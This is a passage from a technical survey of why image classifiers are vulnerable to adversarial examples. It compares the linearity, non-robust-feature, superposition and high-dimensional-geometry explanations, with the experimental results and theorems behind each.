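Tanay and Griffin also built a problem in which a linear model has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class learned weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. Moving an image with a black right half along the gradient turns that half grey at the decision boundary and then white, when the image actually belongs to the other class. They admit the example is artificial, but it refutes the claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions is sufficient by itself to cause adversarial examples.

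They also doubted that linear models on MNIST and deep networks on ImageNet suffer from the same problem. The perturbations that fool a linear model on 3s and 7s are easy to see and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas those that fool GoogLeNet are invisible and look like noise. If the problems are different, the 99% error rate of logistic regression is weak evidence about why GoogLeNet fails.

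### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. A classifier's boundary has to separate the classes within that part, but it also extends beyond it, where it may run very close to the data. A short step off the data can then cross the boundary, even though the classifier gets nearly all real images right.

The nearest-centroid classifier assigns each image to the class whose average image is closer. Its boundary passes through the midpoint between the two averages, perpendicular to the line joining them. If another linear classifier's boundary passes through the same midpoint but is tilted by an angle δ, the distance from each class average to the boundary is multiplied by cos δ, so it approaches zero as δ approaches 90 degrees.

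Such a tilt would normally ruin the classifier's accuracy, but not if it is along a direction in which the images hardly vary. Suppose the images are normally distributed, and their spread in one direction is a thousandth of their spread in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees towards the narrow direction changes the labels of only 0.2% of the images, so the two classifiers would perform almost identically on ordinary test images. In the simplest case, where the boundary has no other tilt, the change also brings the boundary about six times closer to the class averages.

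Overfitting may produce a tilt like this. A model can use a direction of low variance to classify a few difficult training images correctly, with little effect on how it classifies the others. Regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights, limits this. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear SVMs, strong regularisation brought the boundary close to the nearest-centroid one, while weak regularisation left it strongly tilted. The nearest-centroid boundary is not always the most accurate, so some tilt can be useful.

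The remedy has not carried over to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues found that standard forms of regularisation, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, did little to make them less vulnerable. The geometric explanation may still apply, however. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt along low-variance directions. This would explain why adversarial examples for networks trained this way stay closer to the set of natural images, but the conjecture goes beyond what Tanay and Griffin proved for linear models.

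### How linear networks are near an image

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the network computes a single linear function within each. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, devised a way to find every point where a straight line passes from one region to another. They applied it to lines from an image to its FGSM version, choosing cases where the label changed. If networks were linear over that distance, each of these lines would stay within one region.

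In fact the lines crossed many regions, and more per unit of distance than lines of random direction, with a median ratio of 1.36 in one set of results for ordinary networks. For a quarter of the images, though, the ratio was 0.99 or less. Neighbouring regions may have almost the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found an average error of more than 250%. They concluded that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) cites a related observation by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, that the loss curves most sharply along the direction of its gradient.

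These measurements show that a network is not close to linear in every respect around an image. FGSM can still work, because it only needs the loss to rise overall along the one line it follows. In thousands of dimensions, the gradient can change a great deal while its component along that line stays positive. Because the loss curves, however, a single step is seldom the best attack. Recomputing the gradient along the way would gain nothing if the loss were exactly linear, but attacks that do so over many small steps succeed where FGSM fails, especially against networks trained on FGSM examples.

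Qin and colleagues measured the departure from linearity directly. For an image x and a budget ε, they took the largest gap between the true loss and its straight-line prediction:

γ(ε, x) = max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

Here ℓ is the loss and δ is the perturbation. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 against attacks of different strengths, with ε = 8/255. γ was around 10 when the training attack took only one or two steps, and around 0.1 when it took four or more. The networks trained against the one- and two-step attacks had learned a loss surface so far from linear that its gradient was a poor guide for short attacks, although longer attacks could still find adversarial examples. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) links the sudden collapse that can occur in one-step training to the same decline in linearity.

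Qin and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty on γ, together with a penalty on the slope. The reason for including both is the inequality:

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x)

The slope and curvature of the loss together limit how far an attacker can raise it. "Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization" reports that its best CIFAR-10 network classified 52.81% of test images correctly under the strongest attack tried, compared with 49.79% for the same architecture after ordinary adversarial training. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 brightness levels, the method reached 47%, the best result at the time, and trained five times faster than ordinary adversarial training. Sotoudeh and Thakur similarly found that networks trained for robustness crossed up to five times fewer linear regions over the same distance.

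If excessive linearity caused adversarial examples, making a network more linear should have made it more vulnerable. This conflict mostly disappears once slope is considered separately from linearity. The cross-entropy loss cannot fall below zero. If the loss is already near zero at an image, a steep, nearly linear slope would take it below zero in the downhill direction. So a loss that is low and nearly linear all around an image must also be nearly flat there, and small changes to the image will barely raise it. Goodfellow and colleagues instead described class scores that keep changing at a steady rate over long distances. A network is vulnerable because its scores are steep near the data, and linearity makes that steepness easy to exploit.

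### Proofs for networks with random weights

The strongest support for a version of the linear argument comes from theorems about networks with random weights, like those a network has before training. These theorems extend a fact about linear functions, which appeared above as the case of weights with random signs. If w points in a random direction in d dimensions, it is typically nearly perpendicular to any given input x, so the score w·x is only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d, where ‖·‖ is the L2 norm. Moving x along w changes the score by ‖w‖ per unit of distance, so a distance of about ‖x‖/√d is enough to change the score's sign. For an input with 784 values, this is 1/28 of the input's norm. Extending the result to a network requires showing that the gradient hardly changes over that distance, or at least does not shrink much.

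Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that for a random ReLU network and any fixed non-zero input x with d dimensions, following the gradient in very small steps almost always flips the output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. They also ran a small experiment on networks trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. The images were scaled to a length of 28, and most needed a perturbation only a few units long to flip the output.

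*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for narrowing layers, though only for networks with one hidden layer. For smooth activation functions and an input of length √d, the proof shows that the output and its gradient both have a size of about 1, and that the gradient changes by only about 1/√d over each unit of distance. The attacker needs to move the input a distance of about 1 to flip the output, and the gradient barely changes over that distance, so one step is enough. The hidden layer can be very wide, as long as its width does not grow exponentially with d. For ReLU units, whose slope changes abruptly, the proof is harder and requires a hidden layer somewhat wider than the input. Bubeck and colleagues present the result as a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis.

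Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, with only a mild condition on their widths. They also found that the result fails if the number of layers grows fast enough with the size of the input. A random ReLU network then computes almost the same output for every input, so no nearby input is classified differently. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, dropped the upper limit on width and allowed many more activation functions. Their proof shows only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient direction, so the network could still bend sharply in other directions.

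All of these results are for fully connected networks, but image classifiers are usually convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples, but it gave no method for finding them and did not reach the shortest possible distance. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a single gradient step of about ‖x‖/√d, which is the shortest possible distance, flips the output with a probability of at least 95%. They assume random weights, a fixed number of layers that do not widen too much from one to the next, and a smooth activation function. The last assumption excludes the ReLU but allows smoothed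 versions of it, and they conjecture that the result also holds for the ReLU.

### From random weights to trained ones

A network with random weights has not learned to classify anything, so its flipped output is an error only in a loose sense. The theorems show that networks are normally fragile before training, but not whether training removes that fragility. Bartlett and colleagues posed as an open question whether trained networks stay nearly linear and are fragile for the same reason.

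Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, showed that training can produce a non-robust ReLU network with one hidden layer even when a robust one exists. They considered training sets of nearly perpendicular inputs, with no more examples than input dimensions. For such data they constructed a robust network in which each hidden unit responds to exactly one training example. Changing this network's predicted label for any training example takes a perturbation comparable in length to the input itself. They then proved that if training drives the loss to zero, it produces a network in which a much smaller perturbation changes the predicted label of every training example. The proof covers an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

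The same perturbation works for all the examples, added for one class and subtracted for the other. It is a multiple of the sum of the inputs in one class minus the sum of those in the other, so when the classes are of equal size it points from one class average to the other. It is short because the average of many nearly perpendicular vectors is much shorter than the vectors themselves. The nearest-centroid boundary that Tanay and Griffin used as their benchmark lies just as close to the examples on such data, so it may be a poor benchmark there. The theorem does not cover large data sets, but in experiments by Vardi and colleagues the same perturbation changed nearly all the predicted labels even when there were many more examples than dimensions.

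This result places the fault more in training than in the architecture, because a robust network with the same kind of units existed and gradient descent did not find it. The result agrees with Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that networks can represent resistant functions, but it counts against their suggestion that linear units are the root of the problem.

The 2014 argument has held up best as an explanation of why adversarial examples are so easy to find. Montanari and Wu point out that purely geometric arguments can show that nearly every input has an adversarial example close by, but not why one gradient step so often reaches it. Near-linearity along the gradient explains this, but it does not determine which changes to an input a model is sensitive to. In the toy problem with black and white halves, a linear model was sensitive to exactly what a person would look at, while in GoogLeNet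 the sensitive directions looked like noise. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also distinguishes linearity, which makes gradient attacks possible, from the sensitive directions, on which the vulnerability depends. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, list local linearity as one of several proposed mechanisms but still call the geometric reasons for adversarial examples mysterious. In a linear model, the sensitive directions are the weights, which training sets according to whatever patterns in the data predict the label.

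## The explanation from features that predict but are not robust

Patterns that a person would not notice can still predict the labels of photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks are easy to fool because they learn such patterns. In their account, the patterns predict the label on new images as well as on the training set, but a small perturbation can reverse them.

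### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, shifted and scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one over the data. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over the data. A feature is robust if it still agrees with the label on average after an attacker has picked the worst allowed perturbation δ for each input:

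E[min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but the attacker can push its average agreement with the label below zero.

Suppose each input consists of two independent, normally distributed measurements. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages only 0.2 and −0.2, but its standard deviation is 0.1. After scaling, the first has a usefulness of 0.71 and the second 0.89, so the second predicts the label better. An attacker who can move an input by a distance of 0.4 reduces the first measurement's usefulness to 0.42 and the second's to −0.89. The most accurate classifier gives the second measurement 20 times the weight of the first. It gets 98.7% of ordinary inputs right and 8.9% of attacked ones. A classifier that ignores the second measurement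 gets 84.1% of ordinary inputs right and 72.6% of attacked ones.

Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it favours the first of these classifiers. Tanay and Griffin had described the same tilt towards directions in which the data vary little, but they attributed it to overfitting. In this example the tilt improves accuracy, because the direction with little variation contains real information about the class. Ilyas and colleagues proved, for the general case of two normal distributions, that training against L2 attacks makes a classifier act as if the data varied more in such directions than they do, so it gives those directions less weight.

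### A training set filtered through a robust network

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove them from CIFAR-10. They first trained a network adversarially, assuming it would rely mostly on robust features. Then, for each training image, they picked another at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced almost the same activations in the network's last hidden layer as the first image did. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Any feature that the robust network ignored came from the random starting image, so it had no connection with the label. Finally, they trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

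| How the network learned | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images made with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images made with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

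The third network resisted many attacks even though it never saw an adversarial example. Later tests make this result look weaker. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, rebuilt the dataset and measured a robust accuracy of 12.37% against L∞ changes of 4/255, using a stronger set of attacks called AutoAttack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training reached 61.6%. They also used the new network to build another dataset, and its images resembled those made with an ordinary network. The new network apparently still relied on non-robust features, which the filter had reduced but not removed. The experiment still shows that changing only the training images can make a network harder to fool, so the architecture and the training method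 can't be the only causes of the vulnerability.

### Training on wrong labels

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each CIFAR-10 training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that replaces each class with the next one on the list, so that cats become deer and dogs become frogs. They used projected gradient descent (PGD) to perturb the image until an ordinary network assigned it to the target class. PGD takes many small gradient steps and pulls the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. The L2 budget was 0.5, or about 2 of 255 brightness levels per pixel value. The researchers then labelled each perturbed image with its target class and trained a new network on the result.

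To a person, this training set looks like cats labelled "deer", dogs labelled "frog" and so on. But the new network classified 43.7% of unaltered test images correctly when the targets followed the fixed rule and 63.3% when they were random. Guessing would give 10%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 64.4% and 87.9%. Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 33.4% and 62.0%.

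Under the fixed rule, a network that learned from what people see would label cats as deer and get almost every ordinary image wrong. Only the perturbations in the training images connected the label "deer" to real deer. If the perturbations had exploited a quirk of the first network, the second would have learned a pattern that ordinary photographs of deer don't contain, which would not have helped it recognise them. Since it did recognise many ordinary deer, the perturbations must have included something that deer photographs also have.

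The version with random targets is weaker evidence, so the 43.7% from the fixed rule is the safer figure to rely on. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. Random labels are initially unrelated to this feature, but the attack moves it slightly towards each new label, which creates a faint correlation that a network can learn. Under the fixed rule, cats are labelled as dogs and dogs as cats, so the feature strongly predicts the wrong label, and a shift of 0.1 can't reverse that. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect by training a linear classifier only on features known to be robust. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 23.5% after training on the random version and 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on the fixed one.

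Ilyas and colleagues concluded that an attacked network is often using patterns that do predict the label but differ from the ones people use. In training, a faint texture is as useful as a tail or a pair of ears if it predicts the label equally well. On this view, adversarial examples seem like errors because people expect only certain changes to an image to matter, and a network will ignore the other changes only if someone trains it to.

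### Adversarial examples without such features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using patterns of this kind. The method takes the network under attack, f, and ten others trained on the same data from different random starting points. It then looks for a perturbation that minimises:

loss(f, x, target label) + average over the ten of loss(fᵢ, x, correct label)

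The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, while the second keeps the other ten networks' answers correct. A real pattern from the target class should affect those ten networks too, so the search avoids adding one. With L∞ changes of up to 8/255, the search still succeeded against f 98.6% of the time. Newly trained networks gave the target label for only 0.8% of these images, compared with 52.1% of images made with PGD.

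Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with the fixed rule. A network trained on the new images classified 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly and gave 75.9% of them the label of the next class, as expected if it had learned to match the visible objects with the false labels. With PGD images, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. This network also followed the visible object more often than the perturbation, whereas Ilyas and colleagues had found the opposite. The preference evidently depends on the details of the attack, but 23.7% is still far more than the visible objects could explain.

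In Nakkiran's second construction, the data had no brittle patterns. The images were entirely black or entirely white with a little pixel noise, and one label in ten was wrong. A simple linear rule classifies such images correctly even when an attacker changes every pixel by almost half the distance from black to white. A deep network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its classification of nearly every test image after a perturbation about a hundredth as large. The cause was overfitting to the wrong labels, and the same network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data.

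Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), the team behind the original paper, accepted both results in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*. They had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples use predictive features, so that a network with every other fault repaired would still be vulnerable. They also took Nakkiran's first result as support for their explanation. Perturbations that fooled only one network were also useless for teaching another, as one would expect if shared features are a reason for transfer.

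Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested that the second network might simply be reconstructing the first, since the labels are the first network's predictions. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the effect also occurs between networks of different architectures, which can't copy each other's weights. Nakkiran's result also helps answer this objection, because those images are labeled with the attacked network's predictions too, yet training on them doesn't reproduce its ability to classify ordinary images.

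The formal definition has held up less well than the experiment. Nakkiran calls it vacuous, because for any robust feature it is possible to define a non-robust feature that matches it on all real data and differs only elsewhere. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, points out that a robust, useful pattern mixed with a fragile, useless one also satisfies the definition. An attack on such a mixture would alter only the useless part. Under the fixed rule, a new network would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong class and fail on ordinary images. The networks in the original experiment did not fail, so they had learned something that the definition doesn't fully capture.

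### How common each kind is

Both kinds of adversarial example exist, and Crawford and colleagues tried to count them. For each network they attacked, they trained four copies from other random starting points and averaged their outputs. They measured how far this average moved between the original image and the adversarial one, then divided by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the copies respond as if the image had changed class, while a score near 0 means that their average output barely moves. The researchers call examples with scores near 0 adversarial bugs.

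On CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks on an ordinary network scored below 0.1 when the L∞ budget was 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, a common budget in this field. Bugs therefore need smaller perturbations, but attacks with larger budgets almost always alter features that the copies share.

Two further findings suggest that the distinction between bugs and features is real, although the cut-off of 0.1 is arbitrary and four copies of one architecture might share a quirk as well as a feature. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured adversarial images. Ordinary PGD examples kept the target label 95.1% of the time, while examples made by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and usually reverted to the correct label. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks weights where small changes barely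 affect the loss, also affected the two kinds differently. It reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. The average L2 change needed to alter the features stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

### How useful and how alien the features are

If non-robust features are real properties of the data, they might also help with tasks other than predicting labels. Li and colleagues tested this with three methods that learn from images without labels: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They used each method to train networks on images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then added a linear classifier and compared its accuracy with that of the same method on natural images. On CIFAR-10, training on robust features gave at least 79% of the natural-image accuracy under every method.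 Training on non-robust features gave as little as 31%, though these features did well in ordinary supervised training. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

That conclusion narrows the original claim but does not refute it. Ilyas and colleagues had said only that the features predict labels, and a method trained without labels is unlikely to learn a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting them. But the conclusion is evidence against the idea that networks have discovered something about deer or frogs that people have missed, beyond what helps tell these classes apart in these photographs.

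People may also recognize more of the patterns that classifiers use than the look of a perturbation suggests. In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) computed perturbations for the same ImageNet photograph with 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph for each network, and averaged the results. They then inverted the average, as in a photographic negative, and adjusted its contrast. Twelve people saw only the resulting patterns and chose from 20 classes to name the object in the original photograph. Their average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing. The averaged perturbations also worked as attacks, cutting the accuracy of four other networks from 81.8% to 13.2% with changes of 0.02 per pixel value.

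These perturbations partly erased the object in the picture, and the networks were reacting to a loss of contrast too faint to matter to a person. So a non-robust feature can still be meaningful to people. The finding applies less clearly to the relabelled images, whose perturbations had to add signs of a new class. Menn and colleagues found such additions harder to see because they vary from network to network.

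### Interference between features

A rival account locates the weakness in how a network stores what it has learned. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use "feature" for a property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout, that a network represents as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these to represent more features than it has units, which is called superposition. The cost is that each feature slightly disturbs the others. If feature i is present with strength aᵢ and has the direction vᵢ, of length 1, then the network's reading of feature j is:

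aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over every other feature i

On ordinary inputs most features are absent, so the sum stays small, but an attacker can make it large. Suppose 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.05. Raising each of them by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the reading, as if feature j were half present when it is absent. The perturbation would look like noise to a person, because the features it raises are unrelated to each other and to the target.

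Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer units and then recover it. As the networks began to represent more features than they had units, which is called superposition, their vulnerability to attack more than tripled, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to say how much of this applies to real networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In similar small networks, they found that more superposition made the networks easier to attack and that adversarial training reduced superposition.

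For an ImageNet classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction, and only indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a layer's outputs from a few directions at a time. These should do worse when more features share the space, and they did better on adversarially trained classifiers. But the account based on non-robust features also predicts this, since a network that loses its non-robust features has fewer features to store.

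Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, provide the cleanest evidence that interference is enough by itself. In their artificial task each class has its own inputs, and the correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest total. The researchers can therefore recompute the correct label after any perturbation. For a network that squeezes these inputs through a narrow layer, they derived the best attack from class j to class k:

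δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

W is the matrix that maps the inputs into the narrow layer, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions the network uses to identify the two classes. The perturbations that PGD found were almost parallel to the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Every input in this task is genuine evidence for its own class, so the vulnerability came from the compression.

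The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer, a type of image network. They then compared the overlaps between class directions in that layer with how attacks affected classes other than the source and target. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded against the ten-dimensional version, so overlap between class directions can't be the main reason they work there. Features in earlier layers might still interfere with each other, but this comparison doesn't measure that. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

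### Telling the two accounts apart

Ilyas and colleagues hold that a feature's robustness depends on the data and the attacker's budget, so every network that relies on a brittle feature is vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with. The most direct test would be to reduce superposition in a real classifier without changing which features it uses, and then attack it. If the classifier remained just as easy to fool, interference would not be the cause. Gorton and Lewis say that no method exists for controlling superposition in real networks.

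The relabelled images offer a more practical test. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations in them activate combinations of useful features that interfere with the target. A second network could learn from such combinations only if its own features overlapped in much the same way. Networks with different architectures also learn from the images, but their features could still overlap similarly, since Stevinson and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data from different random starting points develop similar overlaps. An experimenter could make the relabelled images with a heavily compressed network, using the fixed rule, and then train two new networks on them, one equally compressed and one with enough dimensions to keep its features apart. If the perturbations contain patterns that predict the label, both networks should learn to classify ordinary images. If the perturbations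 work only through interference, the network with separate features should learn to match the visible objects to their wrong labels, as the network trained on Nakkiran's images did.

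## The explanation from high-dimensional geometry

A geometric explanation would apply to any classifier, whereas the explanations so far depend on what a network learns or how it stores what it has learned. In a space with many dimensions, most points of a large set lie near its edge. The outermost 1% of a ball's radius contains about 3% of its volume in three dimensions, but 99.3% in 500 dimensions. If the inputs that a classifier gets right form a set like this, most of them are close to an input it gets wrong, even when errors are rare.

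### Errors near almost every point

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on an artificial task with 500 dimensions. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors with PGD, keeping every step on the sphere so that the correct label could not change. The nearest error they found was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas no two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were closer than 1.25 to each other.

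They also proved an upper limit on this distance that depends only on the error rate and the number of dimensions, n. If a classifier labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, with p at least one half, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error satisfies:

average distance ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(p)/√n)

The O means "up to a constant factor", and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above its mean that a normally distributed quantity stays below with probability p. For 99% accuracy, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33. If the constant is 1, as in the curve that Gilmer and colleagues plot, the limit at that accuracy in 500 dimensions is 0.10. With one error in ten million, the limit is only 0.23.

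The proof considers the case where the errors are as far as possible from all other points. A cap around a pole has the fewest points near it of any region on the sphere with the same area, which is an isoperimetric inequality. But in n dimensions, the height of a random point above the equator has a standard deviation of only 1/√n, so nearly all points lie close to the equator. In 500 dimensions, a cap with 1% of the area reaches down to a height of 0.10.

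On the spheres, adversarial examples exist because the classifier makes errors, however few, and those errors are avoidable. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, with hidden units that square their inputs, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 axes. With unlimited training data, it separated the spheres perfectly. With a million training points, 325 of the axes were too long or too short to fit between the spheres, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰ because the faults cancel out on a typical input. An attacker only has to move the input towards one of the faulty axes to cause an error.

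### From spheres to images

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result that covers even classifiers with no errors on unaltered inputs. They treat an image with n pixel values as a point in a cube with sides of length 1. They assume that the probability density of a class never exceeds some number U, which would be 1 if the class filled the cube evenly. For any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, a random image is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of an image with a different label, with a probability of at least:

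1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

The exponent includes a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. If U and ε are both 1, the probability is at least 99.3%. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, a perturbation of length 1 changes each value by an average of less than 5 of 255 brightness levels.

The result depends heavily on U. If each pixel value in a class stays within half of its possible range, the class fits into a fraction 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U is at least 2³⁰⁷². The formula then gives a probability above zero only when ε exceeds about 26, an average change of nearly half the brightness range. Real images are more confined than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

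*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) points out that people seem to classify images robustly with few errors, which is a further difficulty for the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable. Gilmer and colleagues also found that networks' errors on MNIST are much closer to typical digits than geometry requires. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but was on average 6.59 away from a random digit. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that the sphere theorem alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice.

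Pal, Sulam and Vidal made the objection precise in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023). They call a class localised if nearly all of its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, and that such a classifier does exist if the classes are also far enough apart.

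Shafahi and colleagues themselves concluded that the data matter more than the number of dimensions. Like Tanay and Griffin, they enlarged MNIST digits, here by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that this does not change the best achievable robustness if the perturbation grows in proportion to the image. Adversarially trained networks followed the theory closely, but ordinary networks became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which the researchers attributed to weak training. CIFAR-10 images have almost as many pixel values as digits enlarged to 56 by 56 but were far easier to attack, which the researchers attributed to the greater variety of the images.

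### What happens when resolution changes

Enlarged digits contain no new detail, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank large photographs of vegetable seeds and food, as well as AI-generated pictures that the classifier had to trace to one of ten generators. They first checked whether the classes were localised by fitting the smallest box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images varied most. For the seeds, the typical side of the box fell from 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96 by 96. At these values the formula above gives a probability below zero for any realistic perturbation, so it guarantees nothing. The boxes may be too small, because the researchers had only a few hundred to a few thousand original images per class and added altered copies to make up the numbers, but a modest error in box size would not change this conclusion.

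They then trained 192 networks, covering four architectures, four resolutions and three kinds of defence or none, and measured the perturbation needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives the results for the most robust network at each resolution, converted from mean squared error.

| Images | Brightness levels per value, 64 × 64 | Brightness levels per value, 400 × 400 | L2 norm, 64 × 64 | L2 norm, 400 × 400 |
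|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated pictures | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The attacks became much less visible at high resolution, although the theorem gives no reason to expect this for localised classes. The total length of the perturbation still rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. It would have risen by a factor of 6.25 if resolution had not affected robustness, as with the best classifiers for enlarged digits. The trained networks therefore became more fragile as the number of dimensions grew. Larger images also contain finer detail, which gives a network additional faint patterns to learn, while the number of original training images stayed the same. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the networks.

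Their paper also extends the theorem to attacks that aim for a particular class. If the network assigns a share V of the cube to that class, the attacker needs an extra distance of only about √(ln(1/V)/π), however many pixels there are. A region with a billionth of the cube's volume therefore lies within a distance of 4 of more than 99% of random noise images. By comparison, two noise images of CIFAR-10's size are typically 22.6 apart. This result doesn't depend on any assumption about photographs, because it concerns noise and the network's regions.

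### The region a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues also studied the network's regions, but focused on their dimension. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to the class with high confidence:

{x ∈ [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9}

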